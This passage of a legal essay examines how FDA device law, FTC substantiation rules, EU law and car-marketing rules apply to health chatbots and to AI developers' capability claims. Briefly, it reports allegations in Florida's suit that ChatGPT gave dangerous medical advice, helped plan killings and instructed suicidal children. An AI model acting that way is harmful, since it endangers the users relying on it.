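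In August 2025 Whoop refused to turn off its blood pressure feature, according to Bloomberg Government's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). A month later the FDA announced that blood pressure products were outside its wellness policy, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices*. The agency reversed that position in its January 2026 guidance, which includes a wristband that reports blood pressure among its examples of acceptable wellness products, provided that the company has validated the values and doesn't imply a medical use. The FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026) ended the Whoop case on 17 June 2026, citing the new guidance and changes Whoop had made to the feature and its labelling.

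Troutman Pepper Locke thinks the FDA is now following its own policy more faithfully by looking at intended use. That may be right, but the agency's original worry was sound, because a falsely low reading is just as reassuring on a band sold as a wellness product. Requiring validation of the readings addresses part of that problem, but it doesn't stop people with hypertension from using the band as a monitor, which the FDA had found them doing.

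### One chatbot under three descriptions

Suppose a company's chatbot answers any health question. A woman types that her calf is swollen after a long flight, and it replies that she has probably strained a muscle and should rest.

The company might describe the chatbot as a source of "general information". If it only explained what a blood clot is, it would probably not be a device. But it has told a particular patient what is probably wrong with her and what to do, and the FDA regards that kind of recommendation to patients as a device function. The wellness exclusion doesn't help, because the answer concerns a possible disease. The modest description would still help the company in practice, because the FDA chooses which cases to pursue. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said in January 2026 that "we're not going to outrun that lion" when asked about products that simply provide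 information "like ChatGPT or Google", according to MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*. In Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, he said the only exception was a claim to be medical grade.

If the company instead says the chatbot "helps your doctor decide", its legal status depends on who uses it. The exclusion for professionals may cover a doctor who enters the symptoms and receives a list of possible causes with the guidelines behind each, but it does not cover a patient who enters them and takes a printout to her appointment. The word "your" suggests that the company is addressing patients. Even when a doctor is the user, the swollen calf is harder to fit within the exclusion, because a suspected clot can need attention the same day. A photograph of the leg would be harder still, because the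 FDA counts any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image. To qualify for the exclusion, the company would have to change the product, for example by limiting accounts to professionals, showing its sources, and refusing photographs and emergencies.

The company states a diagnostic purpose when it advertises that its chatbot "diagnoses as well as a specialist". It can't use the wellness policy, because it has claimed clinical equivalence, or the exclusion for professionals, because it is offering a diagnosis to the public. It would need the FDA's permission to sell the chatbot for diagnosis, and would have to produce evidence that the chatbot was safe and effective for that use. Selling without permission would expose the company to seizure, injunctions and fines.

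A woman who asks an AI product about her swollen calf gets the same bad answer however the company describes the product, but the description changes how much the company has to prove before she can ask. In that respect, device law resembles the moral rule that a rope seller must either test the rope for climbing or stop selling it to climbers. Both have the same weakness, because a company can label its product for a modest use while knowing that customers rely on it for a riskier one.

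### Off-label use and the right to talk about it

Once the FDA has authorised a drug or device for one use, doctors may generally use it for others. The agency regulates products and leaves the practice of medicine to the states, and a doctor may have a good reason to give a child a drug that its maker has tested only on adults. But the maker can't freely promote such off-label uses. If it could, it would have little reason to pay for trials of any use after the first.

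Prosecutors treat off-label promotion as misbranding because the statute does not expressly ban it. They reason that the promotion shows the company intends a new use, that the label lacks adequate directions for that use, and that the product is therefore "misbranded", which makes selling it a crime. The same inference from a company's claims to its intended use brings a chatbot advertised for medical purposes within the device rules.

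*United States v. Caronia* (2012) made off-label promotion harder to prosecute. Alfred Caronia was a sales representative for Xyrem, a powerful sedative that the FDA had approved for certain symptoms of narcolepsy. In 2005 a doctor cooperating with the government recorded him promoting it for other conditions, including insomnia and fibromyalgia, and a jury later convicted him of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug. On appeal, the government argued that his words were only evidence of the drug's intended use. Two of the three judges on the Second Circuit panel thought prosecutors had tried him for the words themselves. They overturned the conviction, holding that the government could not prosecute drug companies and their representatives merely for speech promoting a lawful off-label use of an approved drug. They saw little sense in letting doctors prescribe off-label while keeping information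 about those uses from them. Judge Debra Ann Livingston dissented, arguing that a seller's words are ordinary evidence of a product's intended use. She feared that if courts could not use such evidence, the system of approving drugs before sale would be at risk.

*Amarin Pharma v. FDA* (2015), decided three years later, concerned Vascepa, a purified fish oil that the FDA had approved for people with very high blood levels of fats called triglycerides. Amarin also had a successful trial in people with less extreme levels who were already taking statins, but the FDA refused to approve that use because it doubted that lowering their triglycerides would prevent heart attacks. Amarin wanted to tell doctors about the trial anyway, and went to court before doing so. Judge Paul Engelmayer, in New York, ruled that it could, and that truthful and non-misleading speech of this kind could not be the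 basis for a misbranding charge. He reviewed the company's proposed statements in detail and warned that a balanced statement can become misleading as research advances. Developers should take that warning seriously, because a comparison between one model and a group of physicians may not hold for the model that replaces it six months later.

In January 2025, the FDA finalized guidance that allows companies to send health care providers scientific information, such as journal articles and clinical guidelines, about unapproved uses of approved products. The studies should be sound, and the company should disclose that the FDA hasn't approved the use, along with the studies' limits and any contrary findings. It should also avoid persuasive techniques such as celebrity endorsements. The FDA says it won't treat a communication that follows this advice, on its own, as evidence of a new intended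 use.

All this helps an AI developer less than it helps a drug company. *Caronia* and *Amarin* both concerned approved drugs, which doctors could lawfully prescribe off-label, and the 2025 guidance covers only approved products and professional audiences. A developer that promotes an unauthorised chatbot's medical skill to the public is closer to the seller in *Whitaker v. Thompson* (2004), who wanted to label saw palmetto, a herbal extract, as a treatment for the symptoms of an enlarged prostate. The D.C. Circuit held that the claim made the extract an unapproved drug, and that the FDA could infer the extract's purpose from the claim without violating the First Amendment. Unlike the herb seller, a chatbot developer can argue that its product consists of words. How far the First Amendment protects software-generated medical advice is an open question.

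### Whether ChatGPT has a label to be "off"

The phrase "off-label" assumes a label that a regulator has reviewed. ChatGPT has only terms of use, which OpenAI wrote and can change at any time, so a patient who asks it about a swollen calf isn't using it off-label in the legal sense. Either ChatGPT's health question answering is not a device, or it is a device that the FDA has never authorised. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA lists "unclear intended-use boundaries" among the risks of generative AI, whose general models can end up doing health tasks they were not originally developed for.

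One solution is to attach the label to whatever someone builds with the model. If a supplier uses a general model to make a stroke-detection tool for hospitals, the supplier chooses the purpose and has to test the tool for that purpose. The FDA takes this approach in an August 2026 discussion paper, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, while the model's developer could volunteer technical information for the manufacturer to cite. This is sensible when there is a supplier, but when a patient describes a symptom to a general chatbot, there is no company between the patient and the model's developer.

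OpenAI can fairly object that a general tool shouldn't take on every purpose its users find for it. Parents use the lights on their phones to look at sore throats, and nobody thinks this makes a phone a medical instrument. But phone makers don't hire physicians to help design the light. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians had commented on answers from the company's models over 600,000 times, and that their work shaped how urgently the product encourages people to see a clinician. That work probably made the answers safer, but it is also evidence of design, which the FDA may use to infer a product's intended use. The law therefore gives a careful developer a slightly perverse reason not to involve physicians.

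### ChatGPT Health and therapy chatbots

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA issued its wellness guidance. The product is a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect medical records and wellness apps. OpenAI wrote that the product was meant to "support, not replace, medical care" and was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". It suggested milder uses, such as understanding test results, preparing for appointments, planning meals and comparing insurance. On the same page, OpenAI described the underlying model as "evaluated against clinical standards" and promised "support that people can trust".

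In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), published by the Petrie-Flom Center, students Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that the product is a medical device despite its disclaimer. The FDA may consider a product's design and known use, not only the company's statements. Martin and Peile reason that OpenAI knows people ask ChatGPT about their symptoms, so without safeguards to stop people from seeking diagnoses, diagnosis is part of the product's intended use. The Whoop letter supports their position on disclaimers. The triage study by Ramaswamy and colleagues also supports their argument, because the product told patients how urgently to seek care.

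Their argument is less convincing when they treat the lack of a block as proof of intent. A chatbot that refused every question about a symptom would also refuse to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. They also want the FDA to be required to act, which American courts are unlikely to order. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs for lethal injections, a use the agency had never approved. The FDA declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce.

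OpenAI's position has become harder to defend since January. Its June 2026 comparison of ChatGPT with physicians comes close to the claims of clinical equivalence that exclude a product from the wellness policy. OpenAI could reply that the comparison covered written answers from one of its general models, which it never called diagnoses. But under the FDA's regulation, a product's intended uses can change after it goes on sale, so the January disclaimer doesn't settle what OpenAI intends now.

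The FDA has yet to say which chatbots it considers devices. In Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses New Regulatory Questions for FDA, Medical Industry*, the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey compares the situation with the early days of consumer genetic tests such as 23andMe. Some people argued that those tests were only an information service, but the FDA decided it could regulate them, and Sharkey thinks that decision was right.

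The FDA's August 2026 paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, raises the idea of a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify. A device would undergo benchmark tests and then some confirmation in clinical use. The amount of evidence required might depend on how far the software directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could do. Developers that compare their systems with doctors would then have to pass an assessment somewhat like a doctor's. But as Covington points out, the paper doesn't settle which functions are devices. The FDA also says that the paper changes no policy and doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

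Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want developers to be responsible for how generative AI medical devices perform, because developers are best placed to evaluate them. In September 2026, MedTech Dive could find no medical device on the market that used generative AI in a regulated way. Some plaintiffs have asked courts to pause ChatGPT Health.

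In November 2025 the FDA asked an advisory panel about a hypothetical prescription therapy chatbot for people with major depression who did not want conventional therapy. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the panel hesitated to recommend it for higher-risk patients, including children and people at risk of suicide, without a clinician's supervision. The panel also worried about a version available without a prescription.

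The magazine Reason (2025) argued in December that the FDA should leave wellness chatbots alone, because they don't aim to treat a specific disease and because device regulation is expensive. Registration costs $11,423 a year, before any testing. This objection is serious for a small company whose app teaches breathing exercises. It is weaker for a large developer, and weaker still if depressed people confide in the wellness app anyway. Under the current rules, a company that offers to help users relax and one that offers to treat their depression face very different obligations, even if the same person would download either app.

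### The European definition

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. Article 3(12) defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, the "promotional or sales materials and statements" and the technical documentation. An advertisement can therefore help move a system into a stricter category. A company that promotes its chatbot for triage of emergency patients, for example, has given it a purpose that the Act lists as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks and declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, so the company would have to replace any vague claim about accuracy with a figure.

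The European definition is narrower than the American one because it depends on what the provider specifies and leaves out what the provider knows about actual use. EU medical device law defines purpose similarly. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), a competitor wanted the authorities to treat BioSemi's system for recording brain activity as a medical device. BioSemi said it had not designed the system for medical use. The EU's Court of Justice held that such equipment is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The FDA would have had more freedom to consider who was buying the system.

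The AI Act requires providers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" only if their system is high-risk, and a provider may avoid that category by describing its product modestly. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes responsible as its provider. This rule, too, works best when a company stands between the developer and the user. OpenAI initially offered ChatGPT Health only outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

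### When approval blocks a lawsuit

A claim that brings software under FDA regulation can protect the company from lawsuits by people the software injures. Since 1976, federal law has barred states from setting safety requirements for a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court counts the duties that juries enforce in negligence suits as state requirements. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to open Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The catheter had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the approval blocked his claims of negligence, strict liability and breach of implied warranty, because a jury could not demand a safer catheter than the one the FDA had approved.

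Most devices never go through that review. Makers can usually get clearance through a route called 510(k), by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed a woman to sue over a pacemaker cleared this way. It noted that the FDA spent about 20 hours on an average 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval, and that 510(k) reviews focused more on equivalence than on safety. Most AI devices so far have come through 510(k), so their makers can't rely on *Riegel*. A chatbot that diagnosed patients might have no equivalent on the market. It could then need premarket approval or use an intermediate route called De Novo, whose effect on lawsuits is less settled.

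Even full approval doesn't block every suit. A patient can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's own requirements and state law imposes a matching duty. Courts disagree about whether approval still protects a maker that promotes off-label uses. Two cases concerned Infuse, a bone graft product that surgeons had used off-label in patients' spines. In *Ramirez v. Medtronic* (2013), a federal judge in Arizona held that a company loses the protection of approval when it promotes an unapproved use. The Tenth Circuit rejected that view in *Caplinger v. Medtronic* (2015), because the statute protects the device and doesn't mention how anyone uses it. Courts also disagree about express warranties, where the obligation arguably comes from the company's own promise rather than from state law. Where courts allow such suits, a capability claim may be one of the few things an injured patient can still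 sue over.

These rules could treat two developers strangely differently for the same mistake. Suppose one advertises specialist-level diagnosis and wins premarket approval. If its chatbot misses a clot, the patient probably can't sue over the design. A developer that advertises general information and avoids FDA review would have to defend the same mistake before a jury. A decent argument for this difference is that the FDA has examined the first chatbot and can weigh the patients it helps as well as the ones it harms, whereas a jury sees only the person who was hurt.

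That argument depends on a thorough review. An approved catheter stays the same until its maker asks to change it, while developers update language models often. Covington reports that the FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale, in return for closer monitoring afterwards. If it did and courts still blocked lawsuits, the first patients could be harmed by relying on a claim that nobody had fully tested, and receive no compensation. A court could avoid this by following *Lohr* and ruling that a lighter review does not displace state law. OpenAI cannot argue that FDA approval blocks Scott Winters's lawsuit, because the FDA never approved GPT-4o for any use.

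## Advertising rules that require proof of a software claim

A developer not subject to the FDA's device rules still needs evidence for its advertising claims. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, treats a factual claim about a product as deceptive if the company lacked adequate evidence, which lawyers call substantiation, when it made the claim. The requirement covers every objective claim that an advertisement states or implies, but not puffery.

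### Evidence before the claim

In its 1972 *Pfizer* decision, about a sunburn treatment, the FTC established that a company needs a reasonable basis for its factual claims. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note on the decision, explains that an unsupported claim breaks the law whether or not it is true. The FTC explained in a 1984 policy statement that a company making a factual claim also implies that it has a reasonable basis for it, and that buyers would trust the claim less if they knew the company was guessing. A company that guessed has therefore misled buyers about its evidence, even if the product works.

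Suppose a developer announces in June that its chatbot is as accurate as a doctor, and runs its first tests in July. It broke the rule in June by making the claim before testing it, even if the July results support the claim. The FTC can consider later evidence when deciding whether to sue, how to interpret the earlier evidence, or how broad an order to seek. It often won't sue over a claim that turned out to be true.

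If an advertisement mentions a level of proof, such as "tests prove", the company must have at least that much. Otherwise the FTC works out how much evidence is reasonable from six considerations, known as the *Pfizer* factors:

- the type of product;
- the type of claim;
- the consequences if the claim is false;
- the benefits if it is true;
- the cost of getting the evidence;
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable.

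Under these factors, a developer needs little support to claim that its chatbot writes livelier party invitations, but a lot to claim that it recognises strokes, because a user could die if that claim is false and has no way to check it.

FTC staff ask for "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for health claims. The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2022), which covers health apps and diagnostic tests, says this will generally mean randomised, controlled trials on people. The guidance is the staff's reading of the law and isn't binding. *Misguided*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, objects that the guidance drops the flexibility of the 1998 version. The objection has some force for diagnostic software, because a company can test whether an app identifies cancerous moles by comparing its answers with biopsies, without randomising anyone. But to claim that people make better decisions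 with the app, the company needs a randomised study like the one by Bean and colleagues.

The FTC has to show that an advertisement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. It doesn't have to show that anyone was injured or relied on the claim. For example, it could have challenged HeartWise's website without testimony that Josh Sampson's family had looked at it. But Sampson's widow could not have sued under the FTC Act, because it doesn't let private individuals sue.

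The staff's guidance also defines advertising broadly, to include press releases, interviews and product names, so an executive's remark to a reporter may need evidence. The staff judge an advertisement by the overall impression it leaves, and a disclaimer can clarify a claim but can't contradict it. In one of their examples, an advertisement claims that an app treats acne with flashing lights and adds, just below and in the same type, that the app is for entertainment only. That disclaimer is not enough, and neither is a correction in the terms and conditions, where few people will notice it. If a significant minority of consumers still take away a misleading claim, the company has to change the claim or drop it.

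The 3,500 reviewed responses in OpenAI's June 2026 comparison with physicians are the right sort of evidence for its express claim about how a panel rated the answers. But if a significant minority of readers took the announcement to mean that they could safely ask ChatGPT instead of seeing a doctor, OpenAI would need evidence for that claim too, regardless of its terms of use. Only a survey could show how people read the announcement.

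### "Accurate compared to what?"

The FTC was applying these rules to health software long before chatbots. In February 2015 it announced cases against the sellers of two phone apps, MelApp and Mole Detective. Users photographed a mole and answered some questions, and the app rated their risk of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, as low, medium or high. The FTC alleged that the sellers lacked adequate evidence that the apps could assess this risk, especially in the disease's early stages.

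The sellers who settled with the FTC may not claim that an app detects melanoma unless they have tested it in human clinical studies. MelApp's maker paid $17,963, and Mole Detective's original developer paid $3,930. Avrom Lasarow, who later marketed Mole Detective, agreed to a judgment of $58,623, which the FTC suspended because he couldn't pay.

One of the five commissioners dissented. Ohlhausen (2015), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, agreed that the sellers couldn't support a claim to do better than a person checking their own moles. But she objected that the FTC had never settled what the advertisements claimed, asking, "Accurate compared to what?" The majority thought reasonable people would take the apps to be as accurate as a dermatologist. Ohlhausen saw no evidence of that in advertisements that told users to keep seeing dermatologists, and the FTC had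 no survey of what people understood. She feared that demanding a professional's accuracy from every health app would keep imperfect but useful tools from people with poor access to care.

Her question is the right one to ask of any AI benchmark. GPT-4's bar exam score was near the 90th percentile among February candidates but below the 50th among first-time candidates who passed. The majority had partly answered her worry about imperfect tools by saying that if tests showed an app to be right 60% of the time, the seller could advertise 60% accuracy, provided that the advertisement didn't suggest anything better. Substantiation requires the claim to match the evidence, so a seller can meet the requirement with a poor product by describing its performance accurately.

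According to the FTC, Lumos Labs claimed that playing its Lumosity "brain training" games for 10 to 15 minutes a few times a week was scientifically proven to improve performance at work and school, delay dementia, and reduce the effects of strokes and brain injuries. The company settled in January 2016. It paid $2 million after the FTC suspended most of a $50 million judgment because of the company's finances. The order also requires the company and two of its founders to have scientific evidence before they claim any benefit for "real-world performance". That wording would suit AI developers too, since a high score on a set of medical questions is only weak evidence for a claim about patients.

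### A robot lawyer and a 98% detector

The case closest to a claim of professional skill is the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025). DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the complaint, it promised "ironclad" demand letters and help with suing anyone at the press of a button. Its website quoted the *Los Angeles Times* as finding the robot astonishingly similar to human lawyers, but the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where young people post their own work.

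When someone wanted to sue over an assault, DoNotPay's chatbot asked for a short phrase describing the incident. It answered any further questions or concerns with the same irrelevant message about account settings, then produced a half-page demand for money. DoNotPay had never tested whether the service worked like a human lawyer, and it had no lawyers, on staff or hired, to check the documents. Part of the service ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT, but the FTC held DoNotPay responsible for its own advertising, much as a company that builds a medical device on a general model has to test the device.

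DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It paid $193,000 and had to write to everyone who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The wording of the FTC's order matters more to other developers. It forbids DoNotPay to claim, without good evidence, that a product performs a service "like a professional in the relevant field". The evidence must come from tests or studies by qualified people, using methods that the profession accepts as reliable. The order covers medicine and accounting as well as law.

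This looks like a professional standard, but it applies to the evidence for the claim. DoNotPay doesn't have to draft letters as well as a lawyer would. It can keep selling poor letters if it stops comparing them with a lawyer's and doesn't mislead customers in some other way. (Whether it may draft them at all without a licence is a separate matter.)

Workado claimed that its software could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), its model was trained to classify only academic writing, but customers mostly submitted marketing copy. On non-academic text, the software was right about 53% of the time.

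The Workado case shows how a single accuracy figure can mislead. A developer could correctly measure 98% accuracy on one kind of text, then sell the product to people who use it on another. The same problem arises when a company tests a chatbot on tidy case descriptions and offers it to patients who leave out symptoms. The FTC's order, made final later in 2025, requires Workado to have current evidence for any accuracy claim and to publish a description of that evidence within a day of making the claim. The order required no payment. A 2021 Supreme Court decision, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, had already made it harder for the agency to recover money from companies that deceive people for the first time.

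### One hallucination in 100,000

States have their own laws against deceptive advertising. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records for staff at several Texas hospitals. Pieces had advertised a hallucination rate of one in 100,000, according to LuminosAI's *Old Laws Still Apply* (2026), and Paxton considered the figure misleading. Pieces denied doing anything wrong and paid no fine. It agreed to explain what any such figure in its advertising measured and how it had calculated the figure, or to have an independent auditor back up its claims. It also agreed to tell customers about the harm its products could do.

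The figure means little until someone defines it. A hallucination could be any false detail or only a dangerous one, and the 100,000 could be sentences, summaries or patients. Even with a clear definition, such a low rate is very hard to prove. If testers check *n* outputs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of one in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no errors. LuminosAI, which has a commercial interest because it sells software for documenting such tests, adds that an average across medicine can hide much higher rates in the riskiest uses.

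### What the FTC withdrew

In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an AI order against Rytr, a writing assistant with a feature that produced unlimited customer reviews from very little information. The cancellation may give the impression that the FTC has stopped enforcing these rules. In September 2024 the FTC had accused Rytr of an unfair practice and of giving its customers the means to deceive people with fake reviews. The settlement banned Rytr from offering any such feature.

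Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson later became chairman, and in July 2025 the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell the agency to review orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to the law firm Reed Smith, the decision to set the order aside largely follows the dissent. By that reasoning, the complaint showed only that the feature could hurt consumers, not that it had, and gave too little weight to the tool's honest uses. Rytr also hadn't made any false statement itself.

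Rytr differs in that respect from DoNotPay and Workado, whose own advertising was the problem. Ferguson and Holyoak were on the commission that voted 5–0 to finalise the DoNotPay order, and Ferguson was chairman when the FTC issued the Workado order. When it dropped the Rytr order, the FTC said it would still pursue companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI". Developers now face less risk of FTC action over how customers use a general tool, but they still need evidence for their own claims about it.

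The agency has since proposed inferring much more from developers' marketing. On 1 July 2026 it published a draft policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Keith Fentonmiller, a critic of the draft, describes its theory in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026). Under this theory, consumers expect the most accurate answers AI can give because companies market it as helpful, so a developer that steers the answers towards another goal that users don't expect has probably deceived them. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the agency warns in the draft that companies could face enforcement even if they alter outputs to comply with state AI laws, such as Colorado's.

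Fentonmiller objects that the draft identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer and ignores the First Amendment. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the digital rights group EFF in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the judge of truth. The FTC doesn't have to wait for a deceived consumer, but it must rely on a reasonable reading of an actual advertisement. The word "helpful" is a weak basis for finding a promise of maximum accuracy. If it were enough, nearly every developer would have made a sweeping capability claim without mentioning a single task, and there would be little difference between a company that compares its product with physicians and one that doesn't.

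The agency also holds companies responsible for AI that acts for them. Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A view from DC* in October 2026 that a company's liability under consumer protection law extends to the actions of its autonomous agents. This is similar to the ruling against Air Canada over its chatbot.

### Florida's suit over safety claims

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in state court. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the suit, summarises the allegations. Florida accuses OpenAI of aggressively marketing ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice, helped some plan killings, and gave instructions to children considering suicide. The state wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, restrict how the company collects children's data, and declare the marketing and sale of ChatGPT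 a public nuisance.

The word "safe" is harder to sue over than the figure "98 percent". No product is safe for everyone, and OpenAI can argue that the word is too vague to be a statement of fact. Florida can reasonably reply by citing FTC staff guidance, under which a company that presents a health product as safe should also disclose its significant risks. Under Florida's consumer protection statute, courts must give great weight to the FTC's interpretations. The state would have a stronger case if it could tie the word to something checkable, such as a particular safeguard that OpenAI advertised and that its own tests showed was failing.

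Florida is also asking the court to rule that OpenAI breached its duty of care to the state's consumers. The suit therefore covers both how OpenAI advertised ChatGPT and how carefully it built it, and OpenAI could be liable for one without the other. The advertising claim doesn't require Florida to show that a particular user read the marketing. But the state's consumer protection statute doesn't apply to claims for personal injury or death, so someone hurt by ChatGPT's medical advice would have to sue for negligence or a defective product instead.

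### Complaints to the industry's own referees

Much advertising never reaches a government agency. In the United States, the National Advertising Division (NAD), which the industry runs through BBB National Programs, reviews national advertising and asks companies for evidence to support their claims. Companies can ignore its recommendations, but the NAD can then refer the case to the FTC.

In April 2025 the National Advertising Division (NAD) reviewed Apple's claim that Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, was "Available Now". Apple had not yet released some of the advertised features, including an improved version of the Siri assistant. NAD recommended that Apple change or drop the claim. Apple disagreed in part but said it would comply.

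Two months later NAD considered Microsoft's claims for its Copilot assistant. Microsoft had reported survey results in which between 67% and 75% of users said Copilot made them more productive. NAD didn't think users' feeling more productive showed that they were, and it recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or explain its basis. The decision bears on comparisons between chatbots and professionals, because a panel's preference for a chatbot's answers is also an opinion. Physicians are much better judges of a medical answer than office workers are of their own output, but their ratings don't show what happened to any patient.

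The British advertising code also requires companies to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them. The Advertising Standards Authority, which enforces the code, can make a company withdraw an advertisement, but it can't fine the company or compensate anyone.

### What a carmaker may call its software

Some governments now regulate the words companies use instead of asking for proof case by case. They began with cars, where the IIHS survey suggests that a system's name affects what drivers think is safe.

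In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", since both systems needed a driver's constant attention. In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla had broken the law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences for 30 days, but the department first gave the company time to change its marketing. Tesla complained that not one customer had come forward with a problem. That is no defence under a rule against misleading advertising, though it would end most injury suits. Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend the licences.

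Since 2023, a California statute has also barred carmakers from naming or describing a partly automated system in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car can drive itself.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by tying marketing terms to a performance standard. It lets ministers reserve certain terms for vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving, and makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself without someone watching. Ministers must set the standard for authorisation by publishing safety principles designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". When an authorised vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is generally not criminally responsible for how it drives. The government is bringing the Act into force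 in stages.

Under this scheme, a company must meet a standard before it can make a claim, and it takes on responsibility when it gains that right. An equivalent rule for medicine would let a developer call its chatbot a "doctor" only after the chatbot had matched competent doctors in an official test. That rule would be harder to run than the one for cars, because inspectors can watch a car drive but may have to wait months to find out whether a chatbot's advice was right.

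In March 2025, three students died in China in a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using its driver-assistance system seconds before it crashed. In April, China's industry ministry summoned carmakers and told them not to exaggerate what such systems could do. Reuters reported that carmakers could no longer use terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. The ministry also barred them from using software updates to test unapproved changes on customers' cars. The restriction on updates arguably matters more, because renaming the software changes how people use it but doesn't fix its faults.

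### Could the advertiser's evidence set the standard of care?

An injured person's lawyer might try to borrow the FTC's rule. The lawyer would argue that a developer needs adequate test results before it tells the public that its chatbot recognises emergencies as well as a doctor, and that a developer without them was careless towards everyone who used the chatbot.

These rules fit negligence law better than they first appear to. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that omitting a precaution is careless if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *PL*. Weighing the *Pfizer* factors applies much the same test to one precaution, testing a product before making claims about it. Suppose a trial with ordinary users would cost $1 million, and the developer sees a 30% chance that its chatbot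 has a fault that would cause ten injuries costing $500,000 each. The expected loss is $1.5 million, so the developer should run the trial.

Under the rule, courts would also not have to choose between judging a chatbot as a doctor and judging its developer as an engineer. They would ask what the company knew when it made the claim. That is close to the duty the moral argument supports, which is to take care that people have good reason to rely on a product in the ways its developer invites. The rule would leave records for people who sue AI developers, who seldom start with evidence that useful. The DoNotPay order, for example, requires the company to keep for five years the tests behind its claims and any tests and complaints that contradict them.

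The first serious difficulty, though, is causation. If a developer ran no tests and its chatbot told a woman with a swollen calf to rest, she can show that the company had no evidence for its claim, but she must also show that testing would have made a difference. She has a good case if testing would have exposed a fault that engineers could fix. If the company would only have withdrawn the claim, only people whom the claim had influenced would have acted differently. If the chatbot would have passed the tests and its mistake in her case was a rare one, the lack of evidence did her no harm.

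Private plaintiffs have also had trouble using the rule in court. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals* (2003), an advocacy group sued a maker of homeopathic remedies for false advertising and argued that the company should have to prove its remedies worked. A California appeals court disagreed because state law lets prosecutors demand an advertiser's evidence but requires private plaintiffs to prove that a claim is false. An injured person could try negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute can itself prove a failure to take care. In data breach lawsuits, some judges have accepted the FTC Act as the basis for such a claim, including the judge in the case over the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax. Others have refused because Congress left enforcement of the Act to the FTC.

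The orders are weak authority because they are settlements. No court decided that DoNotPay's evidence was inadequate or how much would have been enough. The FTC can also choose to leave a useful product alone, whereas a jury hears about it only after someone is hurt. Ohlhausen's fear that heavy demands for proof will keep helpful software off the market is more persuasive when those demanding the proof already know that someone was hurt.

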